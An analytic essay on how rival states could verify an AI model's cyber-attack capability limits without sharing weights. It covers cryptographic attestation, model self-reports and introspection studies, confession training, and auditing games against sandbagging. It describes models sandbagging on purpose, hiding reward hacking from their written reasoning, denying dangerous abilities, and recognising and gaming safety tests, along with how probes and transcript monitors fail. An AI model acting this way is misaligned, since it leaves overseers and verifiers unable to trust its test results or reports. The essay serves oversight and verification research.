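# Can an AI System Prove Its Capabilities and Limits to a Distrustful Rival?

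## Who has to be convinced, and of what

Attestation for an AI system is evidence, which another party can check, that a particular system has a stated property. The property might be an ability, the lack of one, or a restraint on what the system does. Such evidence is hard to produce between rivals because the party asking for it assumes the party supplying it may be lying.

Suppose two rival states agree that neither will deploy an AI model above a set level of ability at cyber-attack, such as the ability to break into a defended network without human help. Each has models that it judges to be below that level, and must show this to the other. The simplest way would be to hand over the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that, with the model's architecture, determine what it computes. The other state could then run any test it liked, but it would also have a copy of the model.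 *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda on protecting AI systems, warns that an adversary who steals weights could erase years of a country's technological advantage, and could strip out the safeguards and pass on an unrestrained version. Each state therefore has to convince the other without handing over the weights.

The agreement also covers more than any one model. A state could prove beyond doubt that the model it declared is harmless while running a dangerous one at a site it never declared.

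### What "the system attests" can mean

When an official says that a system "attests" to being under the limit, the evidence could be the model's own statement, a record from the computers that run it, or test results from its developer. Different people could fake each of these.

A self-report is a model's statement about its own abilities, limits or likely behaviour, such as a chat model's answer when asked whether it can break into a hardened network. A developer can easily fake this answer by training the model to deny the ability, adding a hidden instruction to deny it, or routing the question to a weaker model. The answer can also be false without anyone intending it, because a model may make confident statements about abilities it has never exercised, so even an honest developer can pass on a false self-report.

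A processor can sign a statement of which program it loaded, and a computer can generate a mathematical proof that a stated program gave a stated output. With computer records like these, a rival would distrust the people who own, build or program the machines. An owner might open the chip and extract its signing key, or a manufacturer might have left a hidden way in. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, says that rivals would need joint audits of hardware and software to build confidence that no such backdoor exists, and stronger supply chains so that nobody tampers with chips before installation. The Board also mentions that an owner can get around the monitoring, without tampering with the monitored machines, by renting computing capacity in another country.

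Developers now mostly publish test results. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that the Chinese company Tencent released an 81-page document on its Hy4 model with third-party evaluations of severe risks, and that DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. This was rare until recently. In an analysis she cites of 857 model releases since 2021, 3.6% came with a safety report published by the developer. A developer that wants to mislead can change the scores or, less blatantly, choose easy tests, put little effort into them, or test one version and deploy another. An outside tester makes some of this harder, but a doubter will still ask who picked the tester and which version the tester received. The UN Board believes that self-reporting by developers, which rules in the EU, the US and China already require,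 does not replace outside checks.

### Prover, verifier and covert adversary

In cryptographers' terms, the prover makes a claim about its AI system and supplies the evidence, and the verifier doubts the claim and checks the evidence. In the cyber-attack agreement, each state is the prover for its own models and the verifier for the other's.

The difficulty of the verifier's job depends on the kind of cheater it expects. Cryptographers often assume either an opponent who follows the agreed procedure while trying to learn secrets from it, or one who will break any rule at any time. Assuming the first is too trusting for rival states, while protecting against the second can require more resources than anyone will commit. The covert adversary falls between the two. It will cheat if it expects to stay undetected, but it wants above all not to be caught. This describes fairly well a state that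 signs an agreement and values the other side's restraint but would still like an edge.

A verifier facing a covert adversary needs a good enough chance of catching cheating, without having to make cheating impossible. How good that chance must be depends on what the adversary stands to gain and lose by cheating. Wagman (2026) sets much the same goal for an AI pact in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, which is to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the sensible choice.

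The assumption can fail, though. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on lessons from arms control, Daley (2026) accepts that a large enough lead in AI might give one state a lasting and decisive advantage. A state that believed this might not mind being caught if it was too late for others to respond. Daley's example is therefore a more modest bargain, in which the US and China declare large training runs in advance so that neither is taken by surprise, and both go on developing AI. The cyber-attack agreement would be harder to verify, because inspectors can find and count data centres and their power supplies, whereas an ability has no outward sign until someone uses it or tests for it.

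### The tools, in brief

A hash function turns data of any length, such as a file of weights, into a short string of fixed length. Changing one number in the file changes the string. Designers aim to make it infeasible to find two files with the same string.

A commitment is a short published value that binds its publisher to specific data without revealing the data. A state could publish a commitment to its model's weights today and answer questions about that model next month, and the verifier could tell if the state had switched models in between.

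A digital signature is a value attached to a message. Only the holder of a secret key should be able to produce it, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The signature ties the message to the key and makes any later change detectable, but a message with a valid signature can still be false.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. For the cyber-attack agreement, the statement might be that the model inside a given commitment got a particular score on a particular test.

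A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that can sign a statement of what code it ran. Checking that statement from elsewhere is called remote attestation. The UN Board describes how a developer and an evaluator could use such hardware. They agree on the code, one supplies the model and the other the test questions, and each learns only the result. The Board doubts that this arrangement would withstand every attack a state could mount.

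Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations. A verifier might use it to look for abilities that the tests missed. According to the UN Board, current techniques are not good enough to reliably verify a model's inner workings to another party.

### Why secrecy and doubt conflict

A verifier with doubts would like to run its own attacks through the model, study the internals, read the training records and walk through the data centre. From each of these it would also learn something the prover has reason to hide. Even from a precise test score, a rival learns how good the other side's model is at attack and where it is weak.

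The verifier also has secrets to protect. A serious test of cyber-attack ability may include software flaws that the testing state has found and kept secret, and sharing the questions would reveal them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar worry about joint work on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

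Political scientists have studied this problem in arms control. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle is monitoring, which must reveal enough to assure the other side of compliance without endangering the state being watched. Daley gives an example from early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban required on-site inspections, which could also be used for spying. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

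Daley expects the conflict to be worse for AI, because better analysis lets a verifier infer more from whatever it sees, including things the prover never meant to show. This gives the prover a reason to show less. Zero-knowledge proofs and secure enclaves are attractive because they might let a verifier check one fact without learning the rest, but whether they can do so between states is disputed. For checks built into AI hardware, the UN Board reports expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

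A prover could avoid the whole conflict by revealing nothing and giving its word. The trouble is that a cheat would give its word too. Probability theory makes the point exactly. A verifier's odds that the rival is complying, after it receives some evidence, should be:

odds before × (chance of this evidence if the rival complies ÷ chance of this evidence if it cheats)

If a complying state and a cheating state would both announce "we comply", the announcement should leave a verifier's odds unchanged. Suppose instead, with invented figures, that a complying state passes an inspection 95 times in 100 and a cheating state passes 20 times in 100. A complying state is then 4.75 times as likely to pass, so a verifier who began at even odds should be about 83% confident of compliance after a pass. A doubter should therefore not be moved by a statement that a liar could make just as easily, but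 can be moved by evidence that a cheat would find difficult, expensive or risky to produce.

Thorbecke reports that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, reduced the cyber capabilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. The imagined agreement would require something similar. An American official who doubted the reduction would want to know whether a company could have made the same announcement without changing anything.

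### The talks of 2026

The two states in the example have real counterparts in the US and China, which held an official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) notes that more than two years then passed without another. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart the talks, and in September, at the White House, they set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one, following the Trump administration's usage, calls AI "SI", for super intelligence. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was unclear at the time what counted as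 an incident.

Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover good practice in testing advanced models before release. He also said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The meeting produced little. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and Thorbecke found one line on the subject in China's official account, which mentioned coordination, preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he called America's lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyber-attacks, according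 to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of these statements mentions how either side would check the other. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Outside government, writers in both countries have asked for something firmer. Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also bound. Dong (2026), at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that even a sincere safety pledge gives Washington little reassurance if outsiders cannot verify it. Dong is equally doubtful about American evidence, because US institutions write most of the standards by which US companies' models are judged safe. A Chinese verifier could accept that a test result was genuine and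 still object to the test. Dong proposes that scientists from several countries jointly decide which abilities need testing and what evidence to require.

### Authentic evidence, and evidence of the claim

Dong also writes that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights. But the cyber-attack agreement concerns abilities rather than events.

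Suppose one state gives its rival a signed record that the model in a published commitment scored 12% on 400 attack tasks, below the agreed limit of 30%. The record is authentic if the signature is valid, the committed weights were the ones tested, and nobody altered the score. Cryptography and guarded hardware can in principle establish much of this, but they cannot show why the score was low. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have prompted it badly or withheld tools that a real attacker would have. The model may also have scored below its real ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and Dong warns that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Or the 400 tasks may leave out the kind of attack that the rival fears.

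Strong testing can also fail to convince a verifier who cannot tell which model was tested. A skilled team might spend three months trying and failing to get a model to attack networks, then write a persuasive account of the work, but the verifier would still not know whether the result applies to the model in use.

Some technical work separates collecting evidence from judging it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the traffic between a data centre and the outside world to provide raw evidence of how the prover used its computers. Judging whether the prover's account is correct and whether it complied with the rules is a later step. When the account concerns a model's abilities, even an honest prover may be unable to judge whether it is correct. The UN Board observes that developers have difficulty verifying many properties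 of their own models. A state could therefore supply a flawless record and believe its own claims, yet still be over the limit.

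## Decide how much weight to give the model's own account

A developer that cannot fully judge its own model might hope that the model can judge itself. Under the cyber-attack agreement, an inspector with a chat window could ask the model how many of the 400 attack tasks it could complete. Asking would take only a minute, but the reply could be mistaken, or the developer could have rigged it.

### Does the model know?

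A model can describe itself fairly well just by describing AI assistants in general, because assistants resemble one another and its training text includes a lot of writing about how they behave. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) try to separate this general knowledge from self-knowledge.

They used nine behavioural evaluations, on subjects including academic ability, demographic bias, cheating on tasks, lying under pressure and misconduct by AI agents. Each evaluation measures a rate for each of many conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for instance, each condition is an academic subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. The researchers asked each model to predict its own rates, then correlated the predictions with the measurements. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rise and fall exactly together, and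 0 that they are unrelated. The study had twelve model entries from six labs. Six were small or mid-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each run with and without reasoning.

When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves had almost no correlation with their behaviour (+0.04). When they could see the exact test questions, the correlation rose to +0.24. Even this is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because Blandfort and Pawar also asked the same question, with the same information, about "capable AI agents in general", and those answers predicted the model's behaviour at least as well (+0.28).

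The table gives the average correlation for several ways of predicting what a model will do. The last column covers only the capability evaluation, which tests predictions of which academic subjects a model will do well in.

| Source of the prediction | All nine evaluations | Capability only |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from a description | +0.16 | +0.10 |
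| The model, about itself, with the exact questions | +0.24 | +0.43 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, with the exact questions | +0.28 | +0.40 |
| Other models, about themselves, with the exact questions | +0.35 | +0.62 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 | +0.83 |

Several controls rule out more hopeful interpretations. If the answers came from introspection, they should fit the model that gave them better than they fit other models, but the correlations were nearly equal, at +0.27 and +0.25. The models also showed no special insight into their own past results. When Blandfort and Pawar gave each model a record of its measured behaviour, its predictions reached +0.19, while a separate model reading the same record reached +0.28. Neither random answering nor measurement noise explains the weak results. The models gave consistent predictions when asked again, and the researchers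 estimated how well a perfect predictor could have done and dropped the cases where behaviour was too noisy or too constant to predict.

An inspector can learn less from the study about models' abilities than about their conduct. On the evaluations of whether agents follow policy, most of the variation was specific to each model, so models could have shown self-knowledge, but they did not. On the capability evaluation, only about 4% of the variation was specific to each model, because the same subjects are mostly hard for all models. A model could hardly have shown self-knowledge there even if it had some. Skill at cyber-attack may vary more between models than skill at school subjects, but the study did not measure it.

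Going by the bottom row of the table, an inspector who wants to guess where a rival's model is strong would probably do better to test several models at home than to ask the rival's model. But the guess would cover only the model's relative strengths. A correlation can be high even when every prediction is 20 points too low, so the guess couldn't establish whether the model meets a limit of 30% on attack tasks.

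The models' estimates were biased in their own favor. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, their estimates for themselves were 15 percentage points lower, on average, than their estimates for AI agents in general. The gap fell to 9 points when the models saw the exact questions. On PropensityBench, a test of misuse risks, the models denied almost everything, and their estimates were 42 points below their measured rates. On the capability evaluation, where a high score is a credit, naming the model raised the estimate. Attack skill is both a credit and a danger, so it is hard to say whether an honest developer's model would overestimate or underestimate its own.

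Blandfort and Pawar found that frontier models' self-reports were not significantly better than smaller models' (+0.02), though the margin of error allows for a small improvement. When they trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, self-prediction improved on the kind of question used in training. But the training also changed the models' behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they had behaved before it.

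### Signs of real introspection

Other experiments do find that models can sometimes report on what is happening inside them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked a model to talk about a particular word and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Lindsey then subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern that stood for the chosen word. Finally, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought", added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected one.

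A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word, and then identified the word correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and point in the network. In 100 trials with no injection, none of the production models reported one. Lindsey also made the same injections while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The models did not start answering yes, so the injections were not simply making them agreeable. This is good evidence that an internal state can cause a model to report that state accurately, which a conversation alone could not establish.

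The ability is also fragile. Even under the best conditions, the model failed in four out of five trials. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, it seemed to notice the injection in just 2 of 50 trials. The two best performers were the most capable models in the study, and both have since been superseded, so newer models may do better.

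Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied learned preferences instead. They trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, to choose between products on behalf of 100 fictitious characters. Each character had numerical weights for five attributes, such as the price and noise of a washing machine. The training data contained only the choices, not the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighed each attribute, and compared its answer with the weights they inferred from its choices.

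Partway through training, the model's choices followed the hidden weights closely (a correlation of 0.82), but its account of those choices was poor (0.25). Later in training, the choices had improved only a little, to 0.92, while the accuracy of the account had risen to 0.83, even though nobody had trained the model to give accounts. An inspector reading only the accounts could not have told which stage had produced them.

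Atkinson and colleagues then looked for the difference inside the network. They made 32 pairs of models, each with one model that gave accurate accounts of its choices and one that gave inaccurate accounts. They then estimated how much each part of a small set of added weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns of contribution had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, which suggests that an accurate report uses the same parts of the network as the decision. The two groups overlap, however, and while a high score is evidence that a particular model's reports are accurate, a low score is weak evidence either way. Computing the score also requires access to the weights, which the prover is trying to protect.

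These findings are plausibly compatible with the study of the twelve model entries, because an injected concept is present in the activations when the model answers, while a success rate across hundreds of tasks is not. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that such a rate exists only as a product of the weights in use, and that no single pass through the network represents it. If they are right, a model could become quite good at detecting its current internal state and still be unable to predict how many of 400 attack tasks it would complete.

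Even reports of current states can mislead. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were from 0 to 9, and compared the ratings with probes, which read such states from the activations. Where the ratings and probe readings had a significant positive link, the state before the question explained 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, and the state after it explained 13.6%. Asking had changed the state, and a question about the length of the model's last reply changed it just as much. Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, did no better. The study tested moods rather than abilities, but it is a reason not to treat a model's confident number as a measurement.

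Training can supply some of the missing access. Many current models contain sub-networks called experts and send each piece of text to a few of them. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained models to answer questions such as which expert ranked highest for a given word at a given layer. For one of the models, a guess would be right once in 256 times. The answers can be checked against a log of the real choices, but a verifier who can read that log doesn't need the model's answers. Knowing which expert handled a word also wouldn't show whether the model can break into a network.

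### Would the answer reveal it?

Even if a future model knows its own abilities well, a dishonest prover could train or instruct it to deny them, so its answers would be no more reliable. The model might also be more dangerous. Lindsey speculates that introspection could make deception more sophisticated.

An inspector might ask to see the reasoning that many models write before they answer, hoping it is less rehearsed than the answer. Google has published an unplanned test of this. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking, means getting a good score without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the detailed figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon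 Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's actual solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. This was one small run and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to others. Google was not trying to hide anything, but a prover that wanted clean-looking reasoning could deliberately apply the same penalty until the mentions of shortcuts disappeared.

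The prover may not need to train for it. Cheng also points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores very high on a benchmark of how well models can control their written reasoning, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark did not exist yet.

### Training a model to confess

Developers have also tried to make models' self-reports more honest. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a version of GPT-5 Thinking produces its normal answer and then, on request, a separate report, called a confession, on whether it followed its instructions. A second model grades the confession only for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for reporting that it cheated.

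Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If it had broken instructions in half of all cases, it would have left 8.8% of its violations unconfessed. OpenAI attributes almost all the misses to confusion, such as when instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. The error rate is reasonable for a developer monitoring its own model, though OpenAI ran the work at small scale and calls it a proof of concept.

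These results might not hold for a prover that trained its model to give false accounts of itself. In the closest test, OpenAI used a weak, easily fooled grader for both the main answer and the confession. The model learned to fool the grader in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it confessed in nearly every case where it had not complied. OpenAI's explanation is that a truthful account is usually easier to produce than a consistent false one. So confession training can tolerate a weak grader. But a hostile prover would use a grader that rewards denial, and denying would then be the easiest way for the model to score well. None of the experiments OpenAI describes there includes such a prover.

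A subtler prover would train the model to confess to everything except the one ability that matters. An inspector who tested it on known minor faults would then find it honest. The prover might have trouble confining the lie to one topic if honesty learned in one area spreads easily to others. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes a method that trains a model to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked, in the hope that it will also admit to hidden objectives. But the prover can question its own model for months before any inspector arrives and retrain it whenever it reveals the ability, so it seems safer to assume that the prover would succeed.

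The inspector would be better off if it could do the confession training itself, on a copy of the prover's model. But the prover would then have to let the inspector alter the model as well as question it. The retrained copy might also behave differently from the original, as happened in the self-prediction experiments.

### What the inspector can use

A model's denial that it has a forbidden ability deserves almost no weight, like a state's bare announcement that it complies, but a claim to have the ability deserves more. Lawyers call this an admission against interest, because people seldom say things that damage their own case unless they are true. The reasoning is weaker for models, which may claim abilities they lack, but it still applies.

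Suppose, using invented figures, that a model over the limit claims the ability in 10 interviews out of 100, despite its developer's efforts to prevent this, and that a model under the limit falsely claims it in 4 out of 100. An inspector who started at even odds should be about 71% confident that the model is over the limit after hearing the claim, and still about 48% confident after an interview without it. Interviews are therefore worth holding, even though the absence of a claim is only weak evidence that the model is under the limit.

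This assumes that the claim is against the prover's interest. A state that wanted to frighten its rivals might be glad to have a model that exaggerates its abilities. Under an agreement that caps attack ability, such exaggeration would hurt the state, so the assumption mostly holds. An answer that exposes a hidden instruction to deny the ability might be even more damaging, but the inspector would have to rule out that the model had made the instruction up.

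How the inspector asks makes some difference. Blandfort and Pawar learned more by asking models which of two situations was more likely to produce a behaviour (+0.22) than by asking for a rate (+0.04). On PropensityBench, the comparison produced some signal where the direct question had produced only denial. An inspector could ask which of two kinds of network would be easier for the model to enter, and start testing there. It could also ask what AI agents in general can do. If the model's estimate is 40% for other agents and zero for itself, the gap doesn't prove a cover-up, because models show the same bias even when no one has trained them to deceive an inspector.

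The inspector still needs to test any lead from an interview. If a model claims it can break into a certain kind of network, the inspector can build such a network and have the model try. If the attempt fails, either the claim was false or the model is sandbagging.

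## Test for abilities the model may be hiding

A low score on a set of attack tasks can mean that a model lacks the ability or that it is sandbagging (failing on purpose). The verifier can't tell which from the score alone.

The prover may have trained the model to fail tests. Or the model may hold back on its own, for instance because it expects its developer to restrict a version that scores too well. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, add that developers can cause sandbagging by accident, when they try to remove a dangerous ability but only suppress it. So a company like Moonshot could sincerely announce that it had reduced its model's cyber capabilities, even though anyone who retrained the model could easily restore them.

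A prover can also get a low score from an unaltered model by testing it badly. Developers usually work hard at elicitation (the prompting, tooling and training that bring out the most a model can do) because high scores attract customers. A cap on attack ability gives them a reason to want low scores instead. The prover's testers could make little effort, for example by stopping after one attempt. This leaves no trace in the model, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether the poor testing was deliberate or careless.

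### A contest between hiders and testers

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, staged a contest to find out whether testers can catch a sandbagging model. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two sandbagging and three honest. The sandbagging models performed badly unless their input contained a secret trigger, which let the researchers confirm that the ability was there. The red team also gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages in mid-answer, to attract false accusations. A blue team of similar size had to say which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. The blue team had the models' weights and a small honest model to compare them with.

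One sandbagger, Cedar, hid its ability on many kinds of test. The other, Oak, hid only its ability at capture-the-flag exercises, which are security puzzles where a model uses software tools to find hidden text. A state cheating on the cyber-attack agreement would want a model similar to Oak.

The blue team first spent 160 person-hours studying the models without being allowed to train them. It classified only one of the five correctly. It put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three honest models, and the only model it was confident should be deployed, Cedar, was a sandbagger. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the team overstated its confidence, because to win it had to give each sandbagger at least a 90% chance of sandbagging. But one of the honest models was just the small comparison model with extra layers that did nothing. Because it looked larger, the blue team expected it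 to perform better and mistook its weak performance for sandbagging. A verifier who is sure that its rival's models are strong could easily make the same mistake.

The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. For each test, it chose a task that the model being tested had struggled with, trained that model repeatedly on a single correct solution written by a stronger model, and ran the test again. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team raised its estimate that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. In the end, the team judged two of the five models correctly, because it still suspected two honest models and had decided that Oak was not sandbagging. It had run out of time before training Oak on a capture-the-flag exercise. When the researchers did this after the game, Oak gained 35 percentage points.

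| Method | Cedar (hid many abilities) | Oak (hid one ability) | Honest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Nothing suspicious | Odd failures, but an honest model might make them too | Often looked suspicious |
| Trying different prompts | Little gain | Gained 8 points | Often gained as much |
| Probes for deception | Raised scores on many tests | No usable signal | False alarms |
| Training on one correct solution to the same kind of task | Recovered its full ability | Gained 35 points, after the game | Some gained 10 points, and more at tic-tac-toe |
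| Training on other kinds of task | Large gains | Almost none | Sometimes gained |
| Training to stop refusing requests | No gain | No gain | No gain |

Reading transcripts and prompting the model are black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. They failed because Cedar's wrong answers looked like the honest mistakes of a weaker model. They also produced false alarms. An automated transcript reader flagged an honest model partly because its accuracy of 49.9% was so close to 50% that it looked deliberate.

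Probes worked better than anything else the blue team tried before it could train the models. They pointed to Cedar, but the team didn't trust the result. Harmless habits such as double negatives also triggered the probes, and one honest model's readings looked high only because the team had compared them with too small a sample of ordinary conversation. In its review of the field, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also reports that probes vary from model to model and generalise poorly across types of deception.

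After the game, the researchers also added random noise to the sandbaggers' weights, hoping to disrupt whatever suppressed the ability. At the best noise level, accuracy averaged 1.09 times its starting value where the models were hiding ability and 1.04 times where they weren't, a difference too small to justify accusing anyone of sandbagging.

A check that takes less effort comes from clinical psychology, where testers use it to catch patients who fake a disability. On 100 questions with four options each, a person who knows nothing should get about 25 right by guessing. A score of 10 is more than three standard deviations below that, so someone who scores 10 almost certainly knew many of the answers and avoided them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies this check to small language models. When told to underperform, they tended to favour a particular answer position instead of avoiding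 the right answer, which can leave a score near chance. The check doesn't work for attack tasks, because a model that knows nothing about them scores zero, and a model hiding its ability can't score lower.

A verifier should therefore prefer training on the same kind of task, though the evidence for this method is limited. It comes from a contest with one blue team and ten models, counting a practice round. The red team built both final sandbaggers from the same base model. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models with a built-in trigger may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for reasons of their own.

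### What a score after training supports

As an invented example, suppose the two states agree on a set of 200 attack tasks and a maximum success rate of 20%. The prover's model solves 16 of them, or 8%. The verifier then trains the model using a recipe both sides have agreed on, and tests it again on new tasks of the same kind.

In one case the model now solves 18 of the 200 tasks, or 9%. Chance could easily explain the two extra tasks, and the model's true rate is probably between 6% and 14%. The result supports the claim that this recipe can't bring the model up to the ceiling on tasks like these. It is also weaker evidence of honesty, because the recipe may have missed whatever holds the ability back. Oak, for example, barely improved when the blue team trained it on the wrong kind of task.

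In the other case the retrained model solves 70 tasks, or 35%, which is further over the ceiling than chance can explain. The verifier doesn't yet know why. The model may have been sandbagging, the prover's testers may have made a poor effort, or the training may have taught the model something new.

A weak model that isn't hiding any ability can still improve for several reasons. A worked solution shows it the answer format, how to use the tools, and that it should keep going after an error. The solution may also reveal the answer. In the auditing game, training raised most models' tic-tac-toe scores to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same moves and a model could copy the winning sequence. The blue team also kept whichever stage of training gave the highest score, which slightly inflates every model's result.

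The verifier could run the recipe on models whose history it knows to learn how much honest models improve. Suppose 70 in 100 sandbaggers gain at least 25 points, but only 5 in 100 honest weak models do. A verifier who began at even odds should then be about 93% confident that a model that rose from 8% to 35% was sandbagging. If 15 in 100 sandbaggers gain less than 5 points, and 60 in 100 honest weak models do, a rise from 8% to 9% should make the same verifier 80% confident that the model is honest. These figures are hypothetical, because nobody has tested enough models to supply real ones.

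The agreement doesn't have to depend on this, however. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, since a tester who only wants the full ability doesn't have to explain the gain. The two states could apply the ceiling to a model's score after the agreed training. A model that then scored 35% would break a 20% ceiling whether it had hidden the ability or learned it during the training. This is reasonable because its owner could repeat the same cheap training the day after the inspection. Each state should try the training on its own models before it signs. If honest models often gain 10 points, one that starts at 12% could exceed the ceiling.

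### Can any test of behaviour show that an ability is absent?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that governments expect more from tests than tests can deliver. Laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, won't escape human control and has only limited ability to cause catastrophe. But a model that conceals a property during every test produces the same results as a model that never had it. Those results, like a bare promise to comply, therefore shouldn't change the verifier's estimate of how likely the model is to have the property.

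The reasoning is valid if the model's abilities stay hidden in every test the verifier can run. Cedar's abilities stayed hidden through 160 person-hours of testing, but after training its record no longer looked like that of a weak model. A score after training is still evidence from behaviour, although the tester needs much more access to get it. The argument is therefore strong when the verifier can only send the model questions, but much weaker when the verifier can retrain it.

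Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests can show that an ability is present, and can often support narrow limits on ability. Their argument is mainly about claims concerning objectives and deception, though they include "bounded catastrophic capability" among the claims that tests can't support. The cyber-attack agreement could depend on a claim that tests can support or on one that they can't. Tests could support a narrow limit such as "This model scores under 20% on tasks of this kind after this training", but no score will establish a claim of absence such as "This model cannot attack our power grid".

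Defenders of testing answer that governments already act on bounded risks, such as those from aircraft and medical devices. Seth and Sankarapu reply that physics and chemistry limit how those can fail, and that frontier AI has no comparable limits yet. I would make a more modest defence. A hidden ability does harm only when someone draws it out, so the verifier can state who might try and with what resources.

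Suppose a skilled team with the weights, 500 hours of work and a fixed amount of computing power can't raise the model's score above 20%. A criminal gang that steals the weights and has less skill and money will probably fail too. The result is weaker evidence about what the prover could do, because the prover built the model and may know of a trigger the team never found. In the auditing game, however, the blue team knew nothing about Cedar's trigger, and training still always raised Cedar's scores above the level the trigger produced. If that holds for other models, a verifier can set an upper limit on what the prover could get out of the model, at least on the kinds of task the verifier trained it for.

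The tasks also have to be hard enough to find the model's limits. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. The model solved some tasks that METR had never seen a public model solve. METR would have needed harder tasks to set a bound by testing alone.

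Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to add evidence from the model's internals. That may help, but the blue team also had access to them and didn't trust its readings.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use could sandbag without any secret trigger. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well twelve models can do this. The researchers collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which were which. Their measure is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.50. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best. Since the method relies on asking, a model could hide its awareness by answering wrongly.

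Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

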